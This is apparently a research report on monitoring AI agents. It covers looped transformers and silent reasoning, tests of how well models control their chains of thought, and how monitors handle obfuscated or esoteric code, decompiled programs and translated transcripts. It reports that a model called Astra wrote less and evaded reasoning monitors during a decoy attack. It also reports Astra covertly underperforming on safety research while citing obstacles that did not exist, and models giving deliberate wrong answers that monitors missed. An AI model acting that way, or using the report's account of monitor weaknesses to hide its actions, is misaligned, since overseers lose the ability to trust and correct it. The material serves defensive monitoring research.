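Two days before Astra's release in September 2026, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had built it with a technique called recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model of this kind, also known as a looped transformer, can do more of its thinking internally before it has to write anything down. The technique can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

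A looped transformer passes each token through some of its layers several times, rather than once as an ordinary transformer does. If a 100-layer model ran its middle 50 layers three times, each token would pass through 200 layers. The model could then carry out a chain of calculation twice as long before it had to write down an intermediate result, without having to store more layers.

Some safety researchers fear that loops are a step towards "neuralese", reasoning that stays in a model's internal activity in a form people can't reliably read. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop the 2023 monitoring design that combined trusted and untrusted models, said that the news, if true, could be the worst development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do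 little in one step, so on this argument Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and OpenAI gave Hashim no further detail.

Pachocki's figure rules out the most extreme concern, a model that loops internally without limit and writes only the answer. But depth limits how many steps a model can take in a row and is a poor measure of how much it achieves in each step, so a model can become much better at silent reasoning with the same number of layers. The jump in the maths test suggests that Astra has improved considerably, whatever the cause. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth either, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

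Some critics object to the precedent as well as to the amount of recurrence. They want developers to refuse any design that trades monitorability for performance, because a company that accepts a small loss of monitorability for commercial gain may more easily accept a larger one, and its competitors may follow. Pachocki shares part of this worry. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that Pachocki has warned against a race into unmonitorability. Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues called monitorability fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

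The role of Astra's architecture remains disputed. The Stack reported that OpenAI was confident architectural changes hadn't caused the shift in monitorability. OpenAI's system card makes the narrower claim that the architecture doesn't explain why Astra became better at controlling its chain of thought. It leaves open whether the architecture helped Astra reason without one.

### Changing the reasoning on request

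Controllability is how well a model can change its chain of thought on purpose. A model that can't do this will have trouble hiding evidence from a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test called CoT-Control, which adds an instruction about the reasoning to more than 13,000 science, coding and general knowledge tasks. For example, a model might have to reason only in lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that comply.

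Early scores were low. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the study's range as 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. OpenAI's post gives a maximum of 15.4% for current frontier models, which probably excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet because that model was a year old by then. The models understood the instructions, since they complied 38% to 69% of the time when similar rules applied to their final answers. When GPT-5.2 was told not to use the word "XOR", it used the word, noticed the mistake and then used it four more times.

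OpenAI took this as good news but said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. Larger open models had somewhat higher scores, and longer reasoning lowered scores. In one small open model, reinforcement learning cut the score more than tenfold. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores by up to four percentage points.

On question-answering tasks, among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The comparison has to hold length fixed because Astra writes less, and a model that writes less has fewer chances to break a rule. In its own test, the AI Security Institute found 93% compliance for Astra and 48% for Sol, with much lower compliance over longer stretches of reasoning.

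In one example, Sol and Astra were asked which official had a certain nickname and told to think about anything except the question. Sol discussed the rule and then named the likely official anyway. Astra described a sunny room and still answered correctly. The question only required recalling a fact, so Astra had no reasoning to hide. On a problem that requires many written steps, the same instruction would probably prevent it from finding the answer.

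A model that can follow such instructions may still be unable or disinclined to evade a monitor. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. But when researchers ordered Astra to attack a decoy server and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote less and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks, although nobody had asked it to hide them. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack. According to the OpenAI safety report that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

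### What makes models harder to monitor

In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of how these changes arise during a model's development. They tracked two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it controls its chain of thought when it writes one. They found that better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase control.

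The finding about reinforcement learning contrasts with the earlier result, in which reinforcement learning made a small open model's reasoning much harder to control. OpenAI had already noticed the reversal in Astra, whose control over its reasoning increased as reinforcement learning went on. OpenAI was fairly confident that it hadn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it. Astra's ability to reason silently also increased, so the two changes may have a common cause, but OpenAI was still investigating.

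The finding about base models may be more difficult for developers to act on. Researchers judge a base model by how well it predicts text, and measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of the actual text, and N is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to 1/4 would lower its perplexity to 4. Lowering perplexity is a basic goal of training, whether or not developers use loops.

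draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity reliably do more without written reasoning, and argues that architectural changes can add to the effect. If so, a ban on recurrent depth would remove one cause of silent reasoning and leave a more general one in place. The post asks every leading developer to publish how perplexity relates to silent reasoning in its models, as OpenAI has done.

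Pachocki and colleagues describe both measures as imperfect. A model that can solve a maths problem without written reasoning may still write out its plans when it works as an agent for several hours. OpenAI nevertheless expects monitoring to get harder. In Astra's system card, the company said it would not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that a model was well aligned.

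### When there is nothing to translate

A translator can only work with the text it receives. In the notation of Anwar and colleagues, Z is the reasoning, X the prompt and Y the behaviour that the monitor has to detect. If g is any translator that sees only the prompt and the reasoning, then

I(Y; g(Z) | X) ≤ I(Y; Z | X)

A translation can't contain more information about the behaviour than the original did, but it can still help a real monitor a great deal by putting that information into a form the monitor reads well. A key can do the same for a cipher, and a transcript of earlier work can supply what a compressed note left out. If the reasoning is always empty, however, it contains no information about the behaviour, so neither a translation nor a key can reveal any.

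Little or no written reasoning can be a warning sign if a model normally explains that kind of task at length. It is a weak sign with Astra, which also writes little on many harmless tasks. A monitor that flagged every short chain of thought would mostly flag efficient work.

thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* recounts how OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist when it helped them with safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as capability work. In most of the original sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag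 the behaviour as misaligned.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically. He thought it more likely that Astra found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. Astra's reasoning sometimes contained a brief ethical doubt. A monitor could learn to look for such doubts, but their presence doesn't show that the model acted on them. The researchers found the difference by comparing results across matched tasks, which a monitor reading one transcript can't do.

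When reasoning is missing, a monitor can rely on actions if they are plainly harmful, as in the attack on the decoy server. Actions are much less useful when misbehaviour looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to give wrong answers to some multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor received everything except the instruction to underperform, and it flagged almost none of either model's deliberate errors.

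## Monitoring actions written in obscure programming languages or obfuscated code

Many of an agent's actions are programs, and a monitor often has to judge a program before it runs. Code is in one respect easier to judge than prose, because the rules of a programming language determine what each instruction does, while a note like "same fix, no chk" can mean several things. A developer who can't follow a program can also run it somewhere safe and see what it does.

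A program's effect depends partly on things outside its text. Suppose an agent writes a script that deletes every file in whichever folder a settings file specifies. The script is harmless if that is a temporary folder, but it destroys the company's records if the folder holds the customer database. A program can also call a library that the monitor hasn't seen, or load more code while it runs. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei et al., 2026) gives the example of a short JavaScript program that fetches a file from a website and executes the code inside. A monitor can read every line of that program but can't tell from the text what the fetched code will do.

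### Following a program without running it

A monitor that reads code without running it has to predict what the code will do. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested how well models do this on 400 cases. The strongest configuration predicted the exact output 93% of the time for shorter inputs and 77% for longer ones. It correctly predicted the program's state partway through less than 66% of the time. A monitor may need that state more than the final output, because the harm a delete command does depends on which folder the program has selected when the command runs.

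Accuracy also varies with the language. In *SURGE* (2025), models predicted the output of one set of programs best in Python and much worse in Rust, which has strict rules about how programs use memory.

### Writing a language and reviewing it

Most research on little-used programming languages measures how well models write them. *Multi-LCB* (2026) set 1,055 programming tasks in each of 12 languages. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solved 85.6% of them in Python, 60.0% in Go and 58.8% in Rust. Performance drops further in rarer languages. *CangjieBench* (2026), which tests models on a new language called Cangjie, attributes this sharp drop largely to scarce training data.

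Agents can overcome much of their difficulty with unfamiliar languages by running code. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on esoteric languages, which were invented as puzzles and are rarely used for work. With the best of five prompting strategies, GPT-5.4 solved 11.2% of 80 problems in one of these languages, Befunge-98, although models solve the same problems in Python 100% of the time. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), GPT-5.4 worked as an agent that could edit files and run programs without limit, and it solved all 80. Across four esoteric languages, agents' average scores ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4.

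An agent with tools can therefore write code in a language that a monitor without them may be unable to follow. Tools may also help a weaker monitor more than a description of the language would. When Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 written advice on programming in Brainfuck, another esoteric language, it solved only 12 of 80 problems. With a small library of helper code, it solved 64. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library, so tools may not be enough for smaller monitors.

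A monitor has to read code, and reading can be much easier than writing. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) reports that most models fail completely when they translate Java into COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still depend on. When translating COBOL into Java, a model with special COBOL training was correct up to 84% of the time, and much larger general-purpose models did about as well. Those general-purpose models evidently understand a good deal of COBOL that they can't write.

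Programming languages rank differently in tests of code review than in tests of code writing. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) covered seven languages, and its best model identified flawed functions most accurately in Go (81%) and least accurately in Python (66%). *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) likewise found that C and JavaScript were generally easier for models to audit than C++ and Python. But *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) found no significant difference between PHP, JavaScript, Python and Java. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), results differed across five languages, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best in most of them.

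Python's poor results probably have more to do with the flaws tested than with the language. *Beyond Single Bugs* suggests that Python flaws often involve misused libraries, which are harder to spot than the explicit patterns common in C. These studies also used different code in each language, so some of the sets may have been easier. They mostly covered popular languages, so they provide little evidence of how well a monitor would review Cangjie or Brainfuck, where a lack of training text should matter most.

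### Obfuscated and minified code

Developers minify code by shortening names and removing spaces so that web pages load faster. Obfuscation goes further by deliberately making code hard to understand without changing what it does. A reviewer can recognise it by meaningless names, long encoded strings, needlessly tangled logic, and code that generates and runs other code. Obfuscation also makes monitoring more expensive because the monitor has to process more tokens. In an example from Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, it lengthened a program that prints "Hello World!" from 6 tokens to 790.

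Variable names don't affect how a program runs, but models rely on them. *When Names Disappear* (2025) replaced meaningful names in code, and nearly all the models it tested became at least 10 points worse at predicting what programs would do. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes gave the old answers after the test's inputs changed, so some of the models' success on the original code may have come from memorization. A monitor can't have memorized a script that an agent has just written, so the scores on the original code may overstate how well it would do.

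People also find obfuscated code harder. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small open models with 50 computer science students on 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. Each model and student had to give the exact output for a particular input. The table shows how often the students and three of the models were right.

| Reader | Original code | Names removed | Names removed and logic rearranged |
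|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 56.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 19.8% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 31.1% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 37.5% |

Removing names alone had little effect on the two stronger models, unlike in *When Names Disappear*. The functions in this study had fewer than 15 lines, so a model could work through them step by step. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) also found that models did consistently worse on obfuscated Java than on the original code.

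Finding flaws in code is closer to a monitor's job than predicting the code's output. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li et al., 2025) tested 15 models on flawed code in Solidity, C, C++ and Python, and counted a success only if the model named the right type of flaw. After obfuscation, models missed some flaws they had found before, but also caught some they had previously missed. DeepSeek-V3 found 83% of flaws in plain Solidity programs and 74% to 88% after obfuscation, depending on the method. DeepSeek-R1 found 29% in one set of plain C and C++ programs and 5% to 35% after obfuscation. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, the size developers might choose for a cheap first check, were more likely to miss flaws after obfuscation that they had found in the plain code.

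The apparent improvements may partly come from models flagging code because it looks strange. After one kind of obfuscation, Qwen2.5-14B reported a flaw in 80% of flawed C and C++ files, up from 39%, but it named the right flaw in only 17%, up from 8%. Most of the extra reports therefore described the wrong problem. Every file in the comparison contained a flaw, so the result doesn't show how many harmless obfuscated files the model would have flagged.

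### From raw file to readable code

The first step is to identify the language. A file's appearance can mislead. In the esoteric language Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count as code, and the interpreter ignores all other characters. The command the agent uses to run the file is better evidence, because it names the program that will interpret it.

A parser then turns the text into a tree that shows how the instructions are nested. A tool can use this tree to put the code in a standard format, evaluate constant expressions and decode strings. These changes preserve the code's behaviour if every rewriting rule is correct, but they may remove comments, which sometimes explain what the agent was trying to do.

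CASHEWS, a tool built by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, prepares JavaScript packages for a language model to check for malicious behaviour. It decodes the file layer by layer, because one layer of encoding may contain another, and stops when nothing more changes or it reaches a limit. Some values exist only after part of the program has run, so CASHEWS runs that part in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can't harm the real system. It then separates the package's own code from its bundled libraries, keeps the instructions that could affect sensitive operations, and shortens very long names and strings.

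The researchers tested CASHEWS on the 512 largest of 4,884 real files, with three models and two kinds of scanner. It raised the share of files the scanners analysed from 69%–86% to 99%–100%, because the other files had been too large to analyse without it. The share of malicious files they missed fell by up to 18.6 percentage points. The total cost fell by about a third, although preparing a file took a median of 30 seconds. That delay matters little for a package registry but could be too long for an agent that runs hundreds of commands. All four authors have ties to Socket, which sells package scanning.

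The output of CASHEWS is meant for reading and isn't designed to reproduce the original program exactly, so developers shouldn't run it as a replacement. Language models can also rewrite obfuscated JavaScript, but the result can read well and still be wrong, so *JsDeObsBench* (2025) checks whether it is valid JavaScript and still behaves correctly.

Language models can also suggest readable names, which make code easier to follow, but each name is a guess about what the code does. If a model gives the name "backup" to a function that actually sends files to a stranger, the new name hides the problem. In the test by Le and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 64% of the time with meaningless names and 52% with misleading ones, so a wrong name can be worse than a meaningless one. The monitor should therefore see the restored names alongside the originals. Asking the agent that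 wrote the code to explain it would help only if the monitor could check the answer.

### Decompiling and translating

An agent may run a program that exists only in compiled form, as instructions for the processor. Compiling discards names, comments and much of the program's structure, and may rearrange the logic to make the program faster. A decompiler reconstructs readable code from what remains. Traditional decompilers such as Ghidra follow fixed rules and produce C-like code. Newer ones use a language model to tidy up that output or to translate the processor's instructions directly.

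In *SoK*, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this depends on the original language. They wrote the same 50 functions in six languages, compiled them, and had Gemma 4 31B reconstruct them from Ghidra's output, with one chance to fix compilation errors. The table shows how often the reconstructed functions passed their tests.

| Original language | Reconstructed in the original language | Reconstructed in C |
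|---|---|---|
| C | 59% | 59% |
| C++ | 12% | 27% |
| Fortran | 11% | 29% |
| Ada | 1% | 13% |
| Rust | 1% | 10% |

Translating into C worked better than restoring the original language in every case except Go, where the model restored 16% of functions in Go and did no better in C. C has an advantage because Ghidra's output already resembles it. Compiled Go and Rust programs also contain extra code, such as memory management and error checks, that the model struggled to express in C.

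These figures understate how much a monitor could learn. Most of the reconstructed C++ and Rust functions compiled, but the test program couldn't call them because their inputs or outputs had the wrong form. A monitor might still understand such functions. Faulty tests can also lower scores. *ExeBench-FHD* (2026) found nine kinds of problem in ExeBench, a popular test set for decompilers. In three of them, the compiled function lacked information that a real program would contain. Kohli and colleagues took their functions from ExeBench but recompiled them, which may have avoided some of these problems.

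The most readable reconstruction is not always the most accurate. When Kohli and colleagues compared eight tools on C programs, Agent4Decompile produced working functions most often, 58% of the time, but its output was barely more readable than Ghidra's. FidelityGPT improved readability the most, but only 35% of its functions worked.

### When a translation can stand in for the original

If a monitor reads a translated program and finds it harmless, the original may still be dangerous. No general method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave in the same way. Developers usually run both on many inputs and compare the results. If a difference shows up on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

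P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the original program contains a harmful branch that runs on one input in a million, and the translation leaves it out. The chance that 100,000 random tests miss the difference is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. Detecting the difference with 95% probability would take about 3 million tests.

In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) tested decompiled functions with a fuzzer, a program that generates inputs and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code. Among 12,133 functions that had passed every test supplied with them, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on the fuzzer's inputs. In 77% of these cases, the function gave a different result without crashing. One function came with ten tests that never reached its last branch. Two tools produced versions that passed all ten, but these matched the original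 on only 70 and 66 of 100 new inputs.

Language models can make a translation look better while making it less accurate. On 291 functions from GitHub projects, 75% of the translations by Ghidra, a decompiler, compiled, and 74% matched the original on every input the fuzzer tried. After a model called LLM4Decompile rewrote Ghidra's output, 90% compiled but only 62% matched. Even the 62% may be too high, because the fuzzer reached an average of 82% of the branches in these functions and could have missed errors in the rest.

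Some of the rewritten code also lost the flaws a security reviewer would look for. Liu and colleagues took 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities, each function crashing on a particular input. For 183 of them, LLM4Decompile produced a version that compiled, but 25 of those versions no longer crashed on that input. Ghidra's own versions never lost the crash. A reviewer who read only the rewritten code could have concluded that those 25 functions were safe.

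When Ghidra can't determine a type or a name, it leaves an obvious placeholder such as "undefined4". Language models tend to replace these placeholders with plausible inventions. On the GitHub functions, 53% of the versions that contained an invented field, type or function call behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of the others. A monitor could list every name that appears in the translation but not in its input, and treat those names as a warning.

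A translation is therefore most useful for finding suspicious parts, which the monitor can then check against the original. Ghidra and LLM4Decompile made different mistakes, and for 88% of the GitHub functions, at least one of them matched the original. Running both decompiled versions and the original on the same inputs would show which version to trust, at least on those inputs.

Alternatively, the developer could run the translation and discard the original. The monitor would then have read the exact code that runs, and a harmful branch missing from the translation would never execute. However, a mistranslated program may fail at its legitimate job. This could be a good tradeoff for small scripts, which are easier to translate and whose failures do little damage.

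### Static analysis

Static analysis examines a program without running it, for example by tracing whether data from a password file can reach a command that sends data over the internet. Unlike a test run, it can consider branches that rarely execute. It works less well on code whose behaviour isn't determined until it runs.

*Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025) used this kind of tracing to select the relevant lines before a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, read them. On 2,537 packages where tracing worked, out of a collection of more than 7,000, the model was right 87% of the time, compared with 75% when it received the whole code in pieces. The analysis could return nothing for packages that used obfuscation or built code while running. A monitor has to treat an empty result as unread code, because otherwise it would clear the packages that most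 need checking.

Static analysis also depends on knowing what libraries do. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compared traditional analysers with tools based on language models and found that both had incomplete information about library functions. Precise descriptions of those functions substantially improved detection. Both kinds of tool also raised many false alarms, and the lowest overall share of false reports was 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java. Developers may have no descriptions of library functions for a little-used language, and may have to write the analyser themselves.

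### Running the program in a sandbox

Running a program in a sandbox produces evidence that hardly depends on its programming language. Programs must make system calls to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to the internet. If a COBOL program and an obfuscated Python program open the same file, a monitor that can't understand either program can still read the same kind of system call log for both.

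A log can show that a strange program is harmless. Standard Brainfuck has eight instructions, none of which can open a file or use the internet. A Brainfuck program can only read input and write output, so a monitor needs to find out where the output goes.

But the log covers only that run. If a billing script sends records to an outside address on the last day of each month, a test on a random day has about a 97% chance of missing it. The sandbox may also differ from the real system. The deletion script from the start of this section would delete harmless test files if the sandbox contained a different settings file. If the sandbox had no internet access, a program that downloads its instructions would have nothing to execute.

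System calls also reveal little about purpose. They might show that a program read a customer file and sent 2 megabytes to a server, but the data may be encrypted, and the monitor still has to determine whether the user asked for the transfer. Calculations in the program's memory may leave no system calls, so if an agent subtly falsified the results of an analysis, the log could look the same as it would for an honest analysis.

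Developers can reduce the first two problems by continuing to log system calls when the program runs for real. They can also block calls that the task doesn't need, such as internet connections from a script that only sorts files. Blocking these calls protects the system even if the monitor has misunderstood the code.

### Restricting agents to approved languages

A developer could avoid some of these problems by allowing agents to write only in languages that the monitor reads well. When the task doesn't require a particular language, this restriction should hurt the agent's performance little, since agents also tend to write popular languages best.

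Sharma and colleagues' experiments suggest that limiting agents to a short list of approved languages would lower their performance much less than banning programs that generate code. The strongest agents usually wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck instead of writing it by hand, and solved 64 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 79 (GPT-5.4) of the 80 problems. With JavaScript in place of Python they solved 63 and 77, and with Rust 55 and 79. When the researchers banned generators and made the agents write Brainfuck directly, the scores fell to 27 and 29.

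The generator is also easier to monitor than its output. In one case, Opus produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck with a Python generator that used ordinary named variables for things Brainfuck leaves implicit. A monitor could review the Python, run it again and check that its output matched the file the agent wanted to execute. Developers could likewise accept minified or compiled code only if it comes with readable source that reproduces it.

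That rule won't work for all legitimate code. A bank can't replace its COBOL because a monitor reads it badly, and many JavaScript packages arrive already bundled, with no easy way to rebuild them. Some companies also obfuscate harmless code to protect their intellectual property. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe a model that flagged @kittycad/lib, a harmless package with more than 5,000 downloads a week, as malicious only because it contained encoded code. An agent barred from using such packages would fail at ordinary web development. Developers could instead let the agent use these packages in a sandbox with few permissions, and save human review for programs that need more.

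Restricting an agent to approved languages doesn't guarantee readable code. Python can be obfuscated, and a Python program can start a program in another language or build new code while it runs. The restriction therefore has to apply to what the computer executes as well as to the files the agent writes. The operating system can enforce part of it by blocking unapproved interpreters.

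## Translating the text before the monitor reads it

Translating text into English before the monitor reads it lets a developer test one English monitor thoroughly and then add languages without retraining it. However, a monitor that reads a Swahili chain of thought in English depends on the translator, because a developer can't check the translation by running it alongside the original, as they could with a translated program.

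### From identification to review

The pipeline first identifies the language of each passage. It sends English passages straight to the monitor for scoring and translates everything else into English first. Text that the pipeline can't identify or translate should go to a person or a more capable model, because the monitor probably wouldn't flag an empty or garbled translation.

In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a pipeline of this kind for chatbot messages in 132 languages. They started with mBART-50, a translation model that covers about 50 languages. They suspected that it had been trained on little harmful text and might translate such text badly, so they trained it on a million more examples from all 132 languages. Its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 23 to 40 in the languages it already covered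 and from 4 to 19 in the new ones. A second model, with 3 billion parameters, writes an assessment of the English translation and labels it safe or unsafe.

X-Guard labelled 97.2% of English texts correctly, but only 70.4% of texts across the 132 languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to translation failures. In seven languages that both systems support, they compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3, which reads the original text. X-Guard did better in four, including Hindi (85% against 73%), and worse in three, including French (70% against 87%). On 100 prompts that each mixed several languages, X-Guard translated the parts separately and was right 83% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. The texts in the 132-language test were machine translations from English, so translating them back into English was probably easier than translating what native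 speakers write.

An agent's transcript also contains commands, file names and code, which the translator should leave alone. Demirkiran and Ernstberger set rules for this when they translated user requests for their test of agent monitors. File names, addresses, dates and amounts had to stay the same, the translation could not add language about urgency or permission, and its length had to stay within set bounds. Of three attempts, they kept the first that passed every check. A monitoring pipeline could apply the same rules when translating in the other direction and send any translation that fails them to review. But these checks wouldn't catch a wrong verb between two correct file names.

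Translation takes time and money. Suppose a transcript takes 5,000 tokens in Malayalam and 1,500 in English. A monitor that reads the original processes 5,000 tokens. Translating first raises the total to 8,000, because the translator reads 5,000 and writes 1,500, and the monitor then reads 1,500. Translating can still be cheaper if the translator is a small model and the monitor an expensive one. The delay is harder to avoid, because a monitor that has to approve each action can't start until the translator has finished. *CREST* avoids the delay by using translation only to create training data, so its guard model reads the original text.

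### When translation beats reading the original

Suppose an English monitor catches 90% of bad transcripts and has a false-positive rate of 5%. Let s be the share of bad transcripts whose incriminating content survives translation. A transcript that loses this content looks harmless, so the monitor flags it only 5% of the time. The recall of the whole pipeline is therefore

recall = 0.90s + 0.05(1 − s)

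If translation preserves the content 80% of the time, recall is 0.72 + 0.01, or 73%. Now compare this with a native monitor, which reads the original language, catches 65% of bad transcripts and also has 5% false positives. Translation comes out ahead if

s > (0.65 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.71

The incriminating content therefore has to survive translation more than about 71% of the time. The break-even point would be 88% if the native monitor had a recall of 80%, and 41% if its recall were only 40%. The lower break-even point would favour translation in languages that monitors read badly, but s usually falls in those languages too, because the shortage of text that weakens the monitor also weakens the translator.

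Translation can also make harmless text look alarming. If this happens to 4% of harmless transcripts, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 8.4% (0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05). The developer could raise the threshold to bring the rate back to 5%, but if the monitor's scores are normally distributed, recall would fall to about 64% and translation would lose its advantage over the native monitor.

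Using both monitors can do better than either alone. The table assumes that the two make their mistakes independently.

| What the developer uses | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Native monitor on the original | 65% | 5% |
| English monitor on the translation | 73% | 8.4% |
| English monitor on the translation, higher threshold | 64% | 5% |
| Alarm if either monitor flags the text | 91% | 13% |
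| Alarm only if both flag it | 47% | 0.4% |

Flagging a text when either monitor raises an alarm produces many more false positives, but it catches more than lowering the native monitor's threshold to reach the same false positive rate. At 13% false positives, the native monitor alone would have a recall of about 82%, compared with 91% for the pair. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some texts are hard for both monitors. A vague threat, for example, may be as difficult to recognise in the original as in translation.

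A developer could also give one monitor both the original text and the English translation. The monitor could check a suspicious English phrase against the original if it can process the original language well enough. However, it would have to read more tokens, and it might rely on the translation without checking it because English is easier for it to process.

### Toxic comments in 17 languages

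Meta's *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested 27 pipelines on abusive or hateful posts and comments, all written and labelled by people. The pipelines used five translators, including GPT-4o and Meta's own translation model NLLB, and nine toxicity detectors. Eight detectors were small classifiers, and the ninth was a language model acting as a judge.

In 16 languages, the researchers compared the best translation pipeline with the best classifier that ran on the original text but was trained on a different kind of data. Translation had the higher AUC in 13 of them. In the seven languages that had a classifier trained on data from the same source as the test, translation had the higher AUC in only three: Amharic, German and Turkish. The table gives the best AUC for each kind of pipeline in nine of the 17 languages, and uses the number of documents in a large collection of web text to measure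 each language's resource level.

| Language | Web documents (millions) | Original text, classifier trained on other data | Original text, classifier trained on similar data | Translated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| German | 428 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Turkish | 89 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Levantine Arabic | 58 | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | 48 | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
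| Thai | 36 | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 21 | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Amharic | 0.3 | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Four of the 13 wins are weak evidence for translation. In Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, AUC was below 0.5 with and without translation, so both pipelines tended to score harmless comments above toxic ones. These examples come from the same collection as the Hindi ones, where AUC was also below 0.5, which suggests a problem with the collection or its labels. If the labels were reversed, for instance, the same scores would count against translation in all four languages.

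The researchers also chose the best pipelines after seeing the results. This gave translation more chances to do well, because they could combine every translator with several English classifiers, while many languages had only one or two classifiers for the original text. But when they used the same classifier for originals and translations and varied only the translator, translation still did better in 12 of the 16 languages.

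To find out what makes translation useful, *Translate, then Detect* compared one English classifier on translations with one multilingual classifier on the originals. Translation helped more in languages with more web text and when the translations were better, so the paper warns that it could widen the gap between languages. In terms of the break-even calculation, translation quality seems to have fallen faster than the multilingual classifier's ability to read the original as web text became scarcer.

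Amharic doesn't fit this pattern because it has the least web text of the 17 languages but the highest AUC after translation. The translations came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, which beat GPT-4o. The high score seems more likely to come from a quirk of the Amharic test set than from unusually good translation.

### Refusals

Language models trained to avoid harmful content sometimes refuse to translate it. This is a bigger problem for monitoring than for most uses of translation, because the texts most likely to trigger a refusal are the ones the monitor most needs to read. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) had language models translate social media posts, some of them profane, and used a program to detect refusals in the output.

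*Translate, then Detect* reduced refusals in every language by further training Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary translation examples. The trained model also translated every text in a sample of those the original model seemed to have refused. However, the automatic refusal detector was unreliable in some languages, and in Levantine Arabic only 40% of the cases it flagged were real refusals. The training also raised AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of data, but it could make detection worse in low-resource ones.

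A translator's refusal is weak evidence that a text is harmful. Suppose a translator refuses 10% of harmful transcripts and 1% of harmless ones, and one transcript in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 transcripts, it would refuse about 10 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. A refused transcript would be ten times as likely as average to be harmful, but 99% of refused transcripts would still be harmless. A second translator that refuses less often could translate most of them before a person had to look.

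### Model judges

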